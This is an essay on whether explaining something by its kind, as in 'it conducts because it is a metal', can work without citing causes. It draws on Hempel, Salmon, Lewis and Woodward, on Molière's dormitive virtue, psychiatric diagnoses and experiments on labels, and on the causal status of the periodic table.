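# Can Sorting Things into Kinds Explain Them Without Citing Causes?

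## What it means to explain by sorting things into kinds

In a classificatory explanation, we answer why something behaves as it does by saying what kind of thing it is. For example, it is reasonable to say that a wire conducts electricity because it is a metal. Chemists likewise explain sodium's behaviour by its place in the periodic table, and doctors, biologists and mathematicians all give answers of this form, which some writers call taxonomic explanations. We can ask whether such answers explain anything and, if they do, whether they work by giving information about causes or in some other way.

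The question is whether an explanation such as "it is a metal" cites what makes a current flow. The explanation itself does not make it flow. Some philosophers deliberately blur this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon favoured an "ontic" use of the word "explanation", on which explanations are themselves things or structures in the world. The rival "epistemic" use, on which an explanation represents what is in the world, keeps the explanation separate from what it cites and is easier to work with.

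Here, "explain" means to say why something happens or why a pattern holds, rather than how to do something, such as bake a pie. An accurate description is not enough to explain in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose account of a species' appearance may be correct in every detail and still explain nothing that a biologist wants to know. Lauren Ross, in *Explanation in Biology*, goes further and distinguishes classification itself from explanation, along with description and prediction. She points out that sorting guinea pigs by coat pattern is a different task from explaining why one of them has spots.

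Drawing up a classification is different from citing one, so "because it is a metal" may still explain something even if classifying alone does not. A zoologist who lists coat patterns has not yet explained anything, but someone who later cites an animal's kind may explain something else about it.

The explanandum is the fact or pattern to explain, in this case that the wire conducts. The explanans is what explains it, in this case that the wire is a metal. Ross adds a third component, the dependency relation that connects them, and most of the disagreement below is about what that relation has to be.

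### Kinds found by looking and kinds found by proof

A classification is a set of kinds and a rule for sorting things into them. People arrive at classifications in two different ways.

An observed classification groups things by properties that people have observed. People told metals from other materials by their shine and their ability to bend without shattering long before anyone knew about electrons. A derived classification comes from a proof in which someone states assumptions and works out every case they allow. The regular solids are an old example. They are the convex solids whose faces are all the same regular polygon, with the same number of faces meeting at every corner. At least three faces must meet at a corner, and their angles must add up to less than 360 degrees, because at 360 the corner would lie flat. The angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees, so three, four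 or five triangles will fit. Three squares make 270 degrees and three pentagons make 324, but a fourth of either is too many. Three hexagons already make 360. That leaves five possibilities, and all five exist, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 faces.

A list of kinds based on observation can always grow, since somebody may find a new metal tomorrow, whereas a proof rules out a sixth regular solid. But the proof applies to a real object only if the object meets the proof's assumptions, which only observation can establish.

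Researchers have drawn up classifications of both sorts for neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the sum. To train the network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures the error in its outputs and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so people have to work it out afterwards. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks and why they behave as they do.

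### Hempel's model and the flagpole

Modern discussion of explanation begins with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful"). Its most influential advocate was Carl Hempel, who set it out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. On this model an explanation is an argument. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, every statement in the explanans must be true, and at least one of them must be a law of nature without which the argument would fail. The wire passes easily:

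- All metals conduct electricity.
- This wire is a metal.
- Therefore this wire conducts electricity.

So if Hempel was right, a classificatory explanation is about as good as explanations get, provided that the general statement is a law. His example of a true generalisation that is not a law was "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". The board's members form a kind in a thin sense, but being a member does not explain anyone's baldness. Hempel looked for a general way to tell laws from accidental generalisations and admitted that he had not found one.

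Hempel thought that such arguments explain an event because they show that it was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. Causes have no separate role in this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hempel as accepting both causal and non-causal explanations, where the causal ones are simply those that cite causal laws. Mathias Frisch goes further in *Causal Explanation in Physics*, saying that there are no genuinely causal explanations on Hempel's model.

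The trouble came from a flagpole. Ross credits the case to Sylvain Bromberger, who put it to Hempel as a challenge. Take a vertical pole 10 m tall on level ground, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow *s*, the height of the pole *h* and the angle of the sun *θ* obey

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 m long. This is a good explanation of the shadow. We can also rearrange the formula as *h* = *s* × tan *θ* and argue that, since the shadow is 10 m long and the sun is at 45 degrees, the pole is 10 m tall. The premises are true, the law is the same and the conclusion follows, so this argument meets all of Hempel's conditions. Yet the pole is 10 m tall because somebody made it that way, not because of its shadow. We can also deduce the angle of the sun from the two lengths, but this does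 not explain why the sun is at that angle.

If A explains B, B usually does not explain A, even though each can often be deduced from the other. Philosophers call this explanatory asymmetry.

Another counterexample, from Salmon, bears even more directly on kinds. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is such a male. Therefore he fails to get pregnant. This argument has the same form as the one about the wire, since it puts Jones into a kind whose members all behave as the argument requires. It shows that a kind can support a perfectly reliable prediction and still be the wrong one to cite in an explanation. Jones's kind is defined partly by taking the pills, which has nothing to do with the outcome, and Salmon remarked that irrelevant details are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

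Salmon thought both arguments go wrong because they fail to cite causes. Causation supplies the missing direction, since the pole explains the length of the shadow by causing it, and not the other way around. Ross mentions that causal accounts are also attractive because they do not need strict universal laws, which are rare in biology. A gene can explain a guinea pig's brown coat even if the same gene does something different in another animal.

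For these reasons causal accounts displaced Hempel's model, and for some decades many philosophers assumed that all scientific explanation is causal, though the flagpole example does not prove this. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher kept Hempel's idea that explaining an event means showing it was to be expected, but they also required explanations to unify many phenomena. Frisch is right, however, that asymmetry poses a difficulty for any general account that does without causes, because such an account needs another way to determine the direction of explanation.

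### Causal histories, interventions and mechanisms

A causal explanation gives information about the causes of the thing it explains. David Lewis takes the most generous view of how much information is needed, and of what sort. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), he argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example of a car crash, that history includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner, as well as the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. Nobody could state the whole history, so every actual explanation conveys only part of it.

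Lewis allows explanations to be very abstract. They may say only that an event's history includes an event of a certain kind, that the process behind it was biological and not merely chemical, or that the process was a case of resonance. He also uses "event" broadly enough to cover the presence of copper in a sample, so "because it is a metal" can fairly easily count as a causal explanation. The wire's composition is part of the current's causal history, and the word "metal" conveys a little about that composition. On his view, we also answer general questions by describing causal histories. To explain why struck matches light is to say what the histories of such lightings have in common.

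Counting so much as causal information creates a problem, which shows in a case Lewis took from Peter Railton. A collapsing star stops collapsing because the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics, rules out any denser state. On this account, nothing pushed back against the collapse. Lewis replies that the explanation still gives negative information about the causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. But if that counts as causal information, it is unclear what would not.

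Lewis does concede that in another case something is explained without any causal history. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, and having the antibodies *is* his immunity, not a cause of it. Lewis adds that the thing explained (that Walt has some protective property or other) is not an event, and that his thesis covers only events. This matters for classification because people often cite a kind to explain why something cannot happen, and it is far from clear that such a fact is an event.

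James Woodward's interventionism, from his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), is stricter about what a cause is. X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X changes Y. An intervention is a change to X alone, so any change in Y must come through X. For example, flipping a light switch and leaving everything else as it was turns the lamp off, so the position of the switch is a cause of the lamp's being on. Ross uses an on/off switch to illustrate a cause with just two values, in contrast to a dimmer, which gives finer control. A barometer's reading falls before a storm but does not cause it, because turning the needle by hand does not alter the weather.

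This account handles the flagpole case. If we cut the pole down to 5 m while the sun is still at 45 degrees, the shadow shrinks to 5 m. If we instead shorten the shadow by shining a lamp on its far half, the pole stays the same height. The account also handles the pills, because Jones still does not get pregnant if he stops taking them. Woodward concludes that a causal explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the cause changed.

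Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention. The position of the moon causes the tides, though we cannot move the moon. But it must be clear what the intervention would be, and with kinds it is not always clear. To intervene on whether a wire is metal, one can replace it with a glass rod of the same size, and the current stops. But the swap also changes the weight and colour, and arguably it replaces the object instead of altering it. An interventionist can answer that the variable is the material between the two terminals, with copper and glass among its values, and that further swaps will show that colour and weight make no difference. That seems good enough for wires, but it does not follow that every kind has a suitable variable.

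A mechanistic explanation is a causal explanation that cites a system's parts, their activities and their organisation. For example, one can explain how a car's engine turns the wheels by tracing the motion of the pistons step by step through the parts that connect them to the axle.

### What a kind might contribute

A non-causal explanation is one whose explanatory force does not come from information about causes. Using mathematics does not by itself make an explanation non-causal, since the calculation of the shadow uses trigonometry and still cites a cause. A better candidate is Marc Lange's example of 23 strawberries, which nobody can divide evenly among three children because three does not divide 23. Ross distinguishes several families of proposed cases, including topological explanations (the bridges of Königsberg are the standard example), optimality explanations, and "minimal model"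 explanations, which leave out details that differ between systems.

Interventionism allows for such cases. Woodward counts the answer to a what-if question as a non-causal explanation when the question makes sense but no intervention is possible, as with the number of dimensions of space. Other philosophers have built on this to defend a counterfactual account, on which both causal and non-causal explanations show how the thing being explained would differ if the facts that explain it were different. Ross sees a growing consensus that non-causal explanations are legitimate. Michael Strevens, a prominent dissenter, holds that the mathematics in these examples only represents facts about causes.

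So when someone explains a thing's behaviour by its kind, the kind might be contributing any of the following.

- It might be only a name. If "metal" meant nothing more than "stuff that conducts", the reply about the wire would just repeat the question.
- It might be a stand-in for a cause. In a metal some electrons can move through the whole solid instead of staying with one atom, and a voltage drives them along. Someone who says "metal" points towards that cause, perhaps without knowing it.
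- It might carry a proof that differing details do not matter. Copper and aluminium differ in colour and density, and an argument that conduction does not depend on such differences would explain why they behave alike.
- It might carry a proof that the alternatives are impossible. Nobody has ever carved a regular solid with ten faces, because there are five regular solids and none of them has ten. This fits what Salmon called the modal conception of explanation, which he found in the work of D. H. Mellor: to explain an event is to show that it had to happen.

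A single kind may play more than one of these roles. Defenders of causal accounts can easily accommodate the stand-in and dismiss the mere name. The two sorts of proof are harder for them to accommodate, though they can always reply that a proof about which details matter is a proof about which causes matter.

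## Opium and psychiatric diagnoses: when a kind is only a name

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), an examiner asks a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", or sleep-inducing power, and a chorus congratulates him. Philosophers still use the joke against explanations that name a thing's behaviour and then offer the name as the reason for it. If all classificatory explanations work like this, none of them explains anything.

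### Where the circle lies

A dormitive virtue is a power to cause sleep. So the candidate's answer is that opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep, which is what the examiner wanted him to explain.

We can still set the answer out in Hempel's form. Whatever has a dormitive virtue causes sleep; opium has a dormitive virtue; therefore opium causes sleep. The conclusion follows and both premises are true. But the general premise is a definition, not a law of nature, and the conclusion follows without it, since "opium has a dormitive virtue" already means that opium causes sleep. So the argument does not meet Hempel's conditions. It does not meet Woodward's either, because nobody can take away opium's power to cause sleep and then check whether it still causes sleep.

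However, a lot depends on the question. Suppose a man falls asleep at noon and his family wants to know why. "He took something that makes people sleep" is a decent answer, because he might instead have been exhausted or ill. It explains one man's nap by citing a separate fact, the drug's power to make people sleep. The answer is circular only when someone gives it in reply to the general question of why the drug makes people sleep.

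Even then the answer may not be completely empty. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, point out that the medieval scholars Molière was mocking took such words to refer to powers inside the object. On that reading, the candidate is claiming that the cause of the sleep is in the drug rather than in the patient or the setting, which could have been false. A sugar pill may help a patient fall asleep because a doctor has promised that it will, but then the patient's expectation causes the sleep, not a power in the pill. Doctors could test this for opium by comparing patients who take it unknowingly with patients who take a sugar pill they believe is opium.

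On Lewis's generous view, anyone who locates the cause in the drug has given some information about the causal history of the sleep, and so has explained it, though only very slightly. The examiner already took for granted that opium causes sleep, so the candidate adds only that the effect does not depend on what patients believe or where they are lying. He does not say which property of opium causes it. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and in the 1970s pharmacologists found the receptors in the brain to which it binds. These discoveries do explain the sleep, and a chemist can identify morphine without observing its effect on anyone.

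### Diagnoses defined by symptoms

Many psychiatric diagnoses have a structure similar to the candidate's answer. Suppose a boy keeps losing track of his lessons, and his parents learn that he is inattentive because he has ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). For a child to be diagnosed with the mainly inattentive form, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, requires at least six of nine symptoms, such as careless mistakes, forgetfulness and difficulty staying on a task. The symptoms must have lasted six months and must interfere with the child's life. Several must have been present before age twelve, and several must occur in at least two settings, such as home and school. The criteria include no blood test or brain scan. So "he is inattentive because he has ADHD" comes close to "he is inattentive because he meets the criteria for being inattentive".

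By contrast, a patient may cough because she has tuberculosis, an infection with a bacterium that a laboratory can grow from what she coughs up. Many people carry the bacterium for years without coughing, so the infection and the cough are different things, and one can cause the other. Drugs that kill the bacterium usually stop the cough, which is the kind of change under intervention that Woodward asks for. But for most of the disease's history, doctors knew it as "consumption" and recognised it by the cough, fever and wasting. "She coughs because she has consumption" was then much closer to the candidate's answer about opium.

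As with opium, the ADHD diagnosis is more useful for answering a narrower question. If a teacher wants to know why the boy missed an instruction this morning, she can infer from his diagnosis that the lapse probably belongs to a long-standing pattern and that she need not suspect a bad night's sleep or a dull lesson. The diagnosis still does not explain why the pattern exists.

The philosopher Hane Htut Maung defends a more general role for such diagnoses in *Diagnosis and Causal Explanation in Psychiatry* (2016). He accepts that many psychiatric categories are causally mixed. Two people with major depression may have become depressed through different combinations of biological, psychological and social causes, so the diagnosis does not identify a specific cause as "tuberculosis" does. But he argues that a diagnosis can still give weaker causal information, by ruling out some causes or narrowing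 the range of possible ones. For some disorders, we can also learn from the diagnosis how the symptoms affect one another.

This seems right, though it gives the diagnosis a modest role. An underactive thyroid can produce the symptoms of depression, so a doctor who diagnoses major depression after ruling this out has told the patient that her thyroid is not causing her low mood. This is negative information about causes, like the information Lewis relied on for the collapsing star, and the patient still does not know what the causes are. Relations between symptoms are more promising. If poor sleep makes it hard for her to concentrate, then it explains her poor concentration without circularity. But then the explanation is the poor sleep, and the diagnosis only helps the doctor look for it.

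### Why names feel explanatory

People like explanations that contain a name, even when the name adds little. Giffin and colleagues tested this with 160 adults in the United States, recruited online. In one of their four stories, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some participants read that he did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", a word the researchers made up, followed by the same description of the tendency. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the explanation at 4.40 on average with the name and 3.40 without it. That is a large difference for a made-up word to make, although 4.40 is not far above the middle of the scale. Participants also thought that people with the named tendency deserved less blame (4.55 against 5.40).

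The researchers suspected that the name helped because people inferred a hidden cause from it. If so, the name should stop mattering once the explanation mentions a cause. With 160 new participants, they described Depathapy as a condition "defined by" the tendency, and compared this with the same sentence without the name. The name still helped: the named version averaged 4.39 and the unnamed one 3.58. With another 160 participants, they changed "defined by" to "causes", and the name no longer made a significant difference. In a direct comparison of the two unnamed versions, people preferred the one with the word "causes".

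Other ratings fit the hidden-cause account. In the original comparison, participants agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause when it had a name (4.21, versus 3.73 without one), and across the first two experiments these beliefs statistically accounted for part of the name's effect. The name did not make participants significantly more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder or that a doctor had diagnosed it. This is fairly good evidence for the account, but all the stories concern strange human behaviour. The explanations in them also attribute a single act to a general tendency, which makes them less circular than the answer about opium.

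Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman tested fully circular explanations in experiments published in 2018. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* describes one of them. Participants learned that "Carimaeric" is a label for stars whose size and brightness vary over time. They then read that someone asked why a particular star varies in this way and was told that it is Carimaeric. Participants thought this answered the question better if a community already used the label, although the label carried no further information either way.

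The same happens with invented diagnoses. In a conference poster, *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020) described a patient with unfounded worries about parasites, whose psychiatrist hears from a colleague that the patient has "perreptophobia". In one version mental health experts already accepted the name, and in the other the colleagues had just thought of it. Participants learned that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. The 361 laypeople rated the established name as the better answer. Another 360 read about disorders of this kind, and the established name still did better in versions where the symptoms occurred together purely by accident.

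That last result is a problem for the view that names please us only because we infer a hidden cause, since these participants had read that there was none. But wide use of a name also raised their belief in a shared cause, even when they acknowledged that no causal relation existed. Perhaps people infer a cause out of habit and do not fully give up the inference when told it is wrong. Mental health professionals were more critical. They generally rated the uninformative labels as poor explanations and preferred the established ones only slightly, and this preference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the difference between the labels.

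In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found a political version of the effect in four experiments. American partisans thought even circular explanations were more informative if a political community used the label.

Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found a way to weaken a closely related illusion. They gave people circular explanations of scientific facts, such as why some sweets give off light when crushed. Adding technical terms raised the average satisfaction rating by 0.68 from a baseline of 2.81, and invented terms also raised it. When the explanation already described each step between cause and effect, jargon did not increase satisfaction. Participants seemed to assume that the unfamiliar words filled a gap they would otherwise have noticed. In a further experiment, people wrote their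 own explanations and then rated the originals again. Ratings of the circular explanations with jargon fell by 0.42, while ratings of those without it rose slightly. By trying to explain the facts, people apparently discovered how little the jargon had told them.

### "It has four legs because it is a dog"

Explanations by kind can also use familiar words. People say that an animal has four legs because it is a dog, and psychologists call this a formal explanation. Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, argue that we think of some properties as ones a thing has because of its kind. For dogs, having four legs is such a property, but being brown is not. They call the link between the kind and the property a principled connection, and distinguish it from logical, statistical and causal connections. A property can be common in a kind without having a principled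 connection to it. Most cars have radios, but "it has a radio because it is a car" sounds odd, while "it has four wheels because it is a car" sounds fine.

*Tautological formal explanations* notes that some researchers think such answers are tautologies in disguise, although people often find them more satisfying than open tautologies. The answer about the dog is not circular in the way the answer about opium is. A dog that loses a leg in an accident is still a dog, and a vet could identify a dog from its DNA without counting its legs. Someone who gives this answer also tells us that four legs are normal for this sort of animal, so we need not look for anything unusual in its past. But "because they are dogs" does not help explain why dogs in general have four legs.

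Prasada and Dillingham's account concerns how people think about kinds, so their distinction does not settle whether the explanation is causal. People might represent the connection between dogs and four legs as non-causal even though each dog has four legs because of how its embryo developed.

The experiments on labels have a similar limit. Giffin and colleagues say they do not intend their results as advice about which explanations to prefer. Someone who hears a name and infers a hidden cause may be right, as with tuberculosis, or wrong, as with a disorder whose symptoms occur together by accident. The feeling of having an explanation is much the same in both cases, so we need another way to tell a mere name from a kind that explains.

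### The independence test

One test of whether a kind explains a behaviour is whether someone could identify the kind without observing that behaviour. "Dormitive virtue" fails, because the only way to establish that opium has it is to find out that opium causes sleep. "Contains morphine" passes, because a chemist can test for morphine. Tuberculosis passes as an explanation of coughing. ADHD fails as an explanation of a boy's general inattention, because the clinician has to establish the inattention to make the diagnosis. The same test applies to parts of a language model that researchers name after what those parts do.

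How people first came across the kind does not matter. Doctors noticed the cough long before they knew about the bacterium, and "consumption" became a better explanation once they could identify the infection without relying on the cough. The same could happen to ADHD if researchers discovered a difference in the brain that produces the symptoms and redefined the diagnosis around it. A kind that fails the test today may therefore have a real cause behind it, but it does not explain the behaviour that we used to pick it out.

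Passing the test is not enough for an explanation, though. We can find out that John Jones takes birth control pills without knowing whether he is pregnant, but the pills do not explain why he isn't.

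## The periodic table: kinds that carry causal information

A piece of sodium dropped into water fizzes, melts into a ball and may catch fire. A chemist might explain this by saying that sodium is an alkali metal. This explanation passes the independence test, because a laboratory can identify sodium from its X-ray spectrum without putting it in water. But the explanation that cited John Jones's pills passed that test too, so we still need to know whether being an alkali metal is relevant to the fizzing.

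The periodic table lists all 118 known elements in order of atomic number, which is the number of protons (positively charged particles) in the nucleus of each of an element's atoms. Its rows are arranged so that chemically similar elements fall in the same column. Chemists call the 18 columns groups and the seven rows periods. Group 1 contains the alkali metals, such as lithium, sodium and potassium. Group 17 contains the halogens, such as chlorine, which combine readily with other elements, and group 18 contains the noble gases, such as argon, which hardly react at all.

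### Is the table "merely" a classification?

Several philosophers, including Dudley Shapere in 1977, have denied that the periodic table explains anything. Twenty years later Eric Scerri compared the table with Linnaean taxonomy and the Dewey decimal system for library books. He wrote that such systems "do not seek to explain the facts but merely to classify them". Shapere and Scerri both assumed that scientists explain facts by deriving them from a theory, and nobody had derived the table from one.

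In 2014 Andrea Woody added that the table does not reveal causal structure and does not fit the other standard accounts of explanation any better. According to Scerri's *The Periodic Table and the Turn to Practice* (2019), she still argues that the table explains, contrary to the traditional view, and bases this partly on the different ways early chemists displayed the elements.

Ross (2018), in *Causal explanation and the periodic table*, thinks Woody gave up on causes too soon. Chemistry textbooks distinguish "descriptive" chemistry, which records how the elements behave, from "theoretical" chemistry, which explains this behaviour by the structure of atoms. In these textbooks, electron structure "determines" or "is responsible for" what an element does. People usually use such phrases to describe causes, and Ross argues that we should take them literally here.

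### Three criteria for causal structure

To decide whether a chart or diagram contains causal information, Ross applies Woodward's interventionism. The chart must specify

1. a cause variable that can take different values,
2. an effect variable that can take different values, and
3. how the values of the two are related, such that intervening on the cause changes the effect.

In the periodic table, the effect variables are the elements' chemical and physical properties. Some take only two values, such as whether an element behaves like a typical halogen, which we can tell from its column. Others vary by degrees, such as atomic radius, which generally increases down a column and from right to left along a row.

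The cause variable is the atom's structure, meaning its number of protons and the arrangement of its electrons (its electron configuration). A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons. The electrons occupy shells around the nucleus, and each shell has one or more subshells, labelled s, p, d and f, which hold at most 2, 6, 10 and 14 electrons respectively. As the atomic number rises, electrons usually fill the subshells in the order 1s, 2s, 2p, 3s, 3p, 4s, 3d, 4p and so on, where the number is the shell number.

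Two of lithium's three electrons fill 1s, and the third is in 2s. Ten of sodium's eleven fill 1s, 2s and 2p, and the last is in 3s. Eighteen of potassium's nineteen fill everything up to 3p, and the last is in 4s. Each atom has a single electron in a new outer shell and holds it only loosely. When sodium reacts with water, its atoms lose these electrons, and the reaction gives off heat and hydrogen gas, which fizzes and burns.

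The same filling order gives the lengths of the rows, or periods. The first period fills only the 1s subshell, so it has 2 elements. The second and third each fill an s and a p subshell, which makes 8. The fourth and fifth also fill a d subshell, which makes 18, and the sixth and seventh add an f subshell, which makes 32. The seven periods contain 118 elements in total. Chemical behaviour recurs along the list of elements because the arrangement of the outermost electrons recurs.

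Each position in the table corresponds to a value of the cause and a value of the effect. For example, when we move one place from chlorine to argon, the atom gains a proton and an electron, its 3p subshell is full, and we go from a highly reactive gas to one that hardly reacts. Ross describes this as two layers of information. But two layers can match perfectly without either causing the other. One could make an equally neat chart of barometer readings and the weather. The third criterion requires that the chemistry change when someone changes the atom.

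### Turning one element into another

Physicists have been changing atoms in this way for over a century. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported firing alpha particles at nitrogen. An alpha particle is made of two protons and two neutrons, which have no charge. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons. When it absorbs an alpha particle and ejects one proton, it has eight, which makes it oxygen.

Rutherford's evidence was the protons that came out, and he made far too little oxygen to test its chemistry. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie came closer in 1934. They bombarded aluminium, which has 13 protons, and turned a few of its atoms into a radioactive form of phosphorus, which has 15. When they dissolved the metal in acid, the radioactivity escaped with the gas, as phosphorus would under those conditions and aluminium would not. The atoms whose nuclei they had altered behaved like members of another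 group.

Transmutation also helps with a worry about interventions on kinds. Replacing a copper wire with a glass rod arguably swaps one object for another without altering either. In transmutation, most of the original atom remains but belongs to a different kind. Ross adds that the physicists who made new elements used the table to choose which atoms to collide and to predict how the products were likely to behave.

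Linnaean taxonomy fails the same test. Linnaeus classified plants largely by their sexual organs, for example by counting the stamens (the parts that make pollen). A botanist can use the count to identify a plant, but the classification contains no information about what would change in the plant if it had one more stamen, or why it has the number it does. The Dewey system also fails, since moving a chemistry textbook to the religion shelves does not change its text. Ross allows that other classifications include causes, so a system can both classify and explain.

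Weber, Lefevere and Gonzalez Barman (2021), in *Quantum mechanical atom models, legitimate explanations and mechanisms*, accept that atomic structure explains chemical behaviour but deny that the periodic table does. They compare the table to a measurement of the flagpole's height. The table supplies a starting fact, such as lithium's having one outer electron, and chemists must get the rest of the explanation from theory. They conclude that the table itself is non-causal.

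They are right that nobody could learn from the chart alone why a loosely held electron matters. This counts against Ross's claim that the chart meets the third criterion unaided, but it matters less for classificatory explanation. The height of the pole is a cause of the shadow's length even if we measured the height with a tape and looked up the trigonometry in a book. Likewise, someone who says that sodium is an alkali metal tells us something about its atoms that makes a difference to what happens in water, even if the listener doesn't know enough chemistry to see why.

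### Tellurium, iodine and the wrong variable

The first periodic tables contained no such information. When Dmitri Mendeleev published his in 1869, nobody knew about protons or electrons, and he ordered the elements by atomic weight. This worked for most elements but failed for tellurium and iodine. Iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, so it belongs with the halogens, and tellurium belongs one column to the left, with selenium. But tellurium has the higher atomic weight, about 127.6 against 126.9, so ordering strictly by weight puts each in the other's column.

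Mendeleev put tellurium before iodine because of their chemistry. He supposed that their atomic weights had been measured wrongly, but the mistake was in ordering the elements by weight. In 1913 and 1914 Henry Moseley showed that the elements' X-ray spectra vary with atomic number rather than weight. Tellurium has 52 protons and iodine has 53, so Mendeleev's order was correct. Tellurium weighs more because its atoms have about 76 neutrons on average, while those of natural iodine have 74.

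We can test whether weight causes chemical behaviour by changing the weight alone. Adding two neutrons to a tellurium atom makes it heavier, but it still behaves like tellurium, not like iodine or any later element. Extra weight can make some difference, especially in hydrogen, whose heavy form often reacts more slowly. But Ross is right that nobody could produce the periodic pattern by varying only weight.

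Mendeleev left gaps in his table for elements that nobody had seen, including two with estimated weights of 68 and 70, which chemists later filled with gallium (69.7) and germanium (72.6). His predictions worked because atomic weight usually rises with the number of protons, which fixes the number of electrons. Ross compares atomic weight to a biomarker, which doctors can use to predict a disease that it does not cause.

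Mendeleev did not claim to have explained the pattern. He wrote that chemists were "capable of discovering the law, but not of knowing its true cause". The pattern also did not lead him to expect the noble gases. When chemists discovered argon in the 1890s, he at first denied that it was a new element, and chemists eventually had to add a group to the table. Such surprises are less likely with atomic numbers, because no atom can have a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18.

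This is awkward for Hempel. From an ordering by weight and a periodic law, one can deduce roughly how an element of weight 70 will behave. Tellurium is a reason to doubt the law as Mendeleev stated it, but if the law is true, Hempel would have to call the deduction an explanation. Mendeleev himself thought the explanation was still missing.

### How much does the electron configuration do?

In *Causation, Electronic Configurations and the Periodic Table*, Scerri (2021) replies to Ross that the charge of the nucleus governs chemical behaviour as much as the electrons do. He argues that a proper analysis must follow the interactions between nuclei and electrons, which chemists do using the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. He therefore considers electron configurations causes only in a "weak sense", rather like the causes cited in folk physics, the everyday understanding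 of how objects move.

A comparison of sodium and neon supports him on the nucleus. A sodium atom that has lost its outer electron has ten electrons, arranged as they are in neon. But it has eleven protons to neon's ten, so it carries a positive charge and forms salt crystals with chlorine, which neon does not. The same electron configuration can therefore accompany very different behaviour. Transmutation cannot separate the effect of the nucleus from that of the electrons, because changing the number of protons also changes the number of electrons in the neutral atom.

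Some interventions change an atom's electron configuration without changing its nuclear charge. Removing one electron from a sodium atom, for example, turns an atom that reacts violently with water into one that dissolves in it quietly. So by Woodward's standard the configuration is a cause, and so is the nuclear charge. Ross had already said that both contribute, so Ross and Scerri disagree less than they seem to. Scerri also argues that "it has one outer electron" is a rough summary of a complicated interaction, but a rough description of a cause is still causal information.

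Scerri had objected that nobody has derived the filling order of the subshells from quantum mechanics, and the order has exceptions. Ross answers that if an explanation had to explain everything it relied on, nobody would ever have explained anything. This seems right. We can explain the sodium fire by the loose electron and leave open why electrons fill 4s before 3d.

Weber and colleagues raise a different doubt, about what sort of explanation this is. They work through the example of lithium. A lithium atom has one electron in its outermost shell. Atoms tend to lose, gain or share electrons until they reach a stable configuration like that of a noble gas, so lithium readily loses that electron. In solid lithium, the released electrons are mobile and carry current, as in any metal, so lithium conducts well. By the same principles, helium does not conduct, because its only shell is full.

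Weber and colleagues argue that this explanation is structural rather than mechanistic, because a configuration describes where the electrons are, not what they do. They still count it as an explanation because conductivity physically depends on the structure, a requirement they take from Woodward. So even if the explanation isn't mechanistic, their argument gives us no reason to stop calling it causal.

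Walt's case gives a better reason for doubt. Having antibodies was his immunity, so the antibodies did not cause it. Likewise, having electrons that are free to flow may be what makes lithium count as a conductor, rather than cause it to be one. Even so, the free electrons help to cause any particular current, just as Walt's antibodies help to stop a particular infection.

### One periodic law or many?

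Seifert argues in *The many laws of the periodic table* that there are many periodic laws, although chemists often speak of "the periodic law". Candidates include "halogens are highly reactive" and "lanthanum reacts with halogens", and there are more for the other elements, groups and periods. These statements support claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, if this lump of metal were gold, it would be malleable. The statement about the bald school board doesn't support such claims, since a man with a full head of hair would not have gone bald by joining the board.

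These laws hold only under certain conditions. Lanthanum, for example, reacts with halogens only within a certain range of temperature and pressure, and only if the samples are pure enough. Philosophers call such generalisations *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. Some may also fail for very heavy elements. Flerovium, element 114, sits below lead in group 14, but Seifert cites experiments suggesting that it is closer in volatility and reactivity to radon, a noble gas. Physicists expect such oddities because a nucleus with so much charge alters the energies of the electrons around it, which again supports Scerri's point about the nucleus.

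Scerri has also argued that the table is redundant, since quantum mechanics and electron configurations provide the whole explanation. Seifert replies that we should distinguish explaining a law from using it to explain something else. Statistical mechanics may explain why the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related as they are, but we can still use the relation to explain why a particular tyre is harder on a hot day. Similarly, the fact that actinium reacts rapidly with oxygen can help explain why one sample tarnished this morning, although it does not explain why actinium reacts with oxygen. This explanation has the same limits as the one in the case of the man who fell asleep at noon.

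If there are laws about both groups and single elements, they might seem to compete. Seifert discusses this problem for reactions in *Chemical causal relations across different levels of description*. When hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce salt and water, we can say the water formed because those two substances met or because an acid met a base. If both are causes, the water seems to have one cause too many. Seifert answers that "acid" stands to "hydrochloric acid" as "red" stands to "scarlet". When a scarlet flag angers someone by being red, the red and the scarlet are not two separate causes of the anger.

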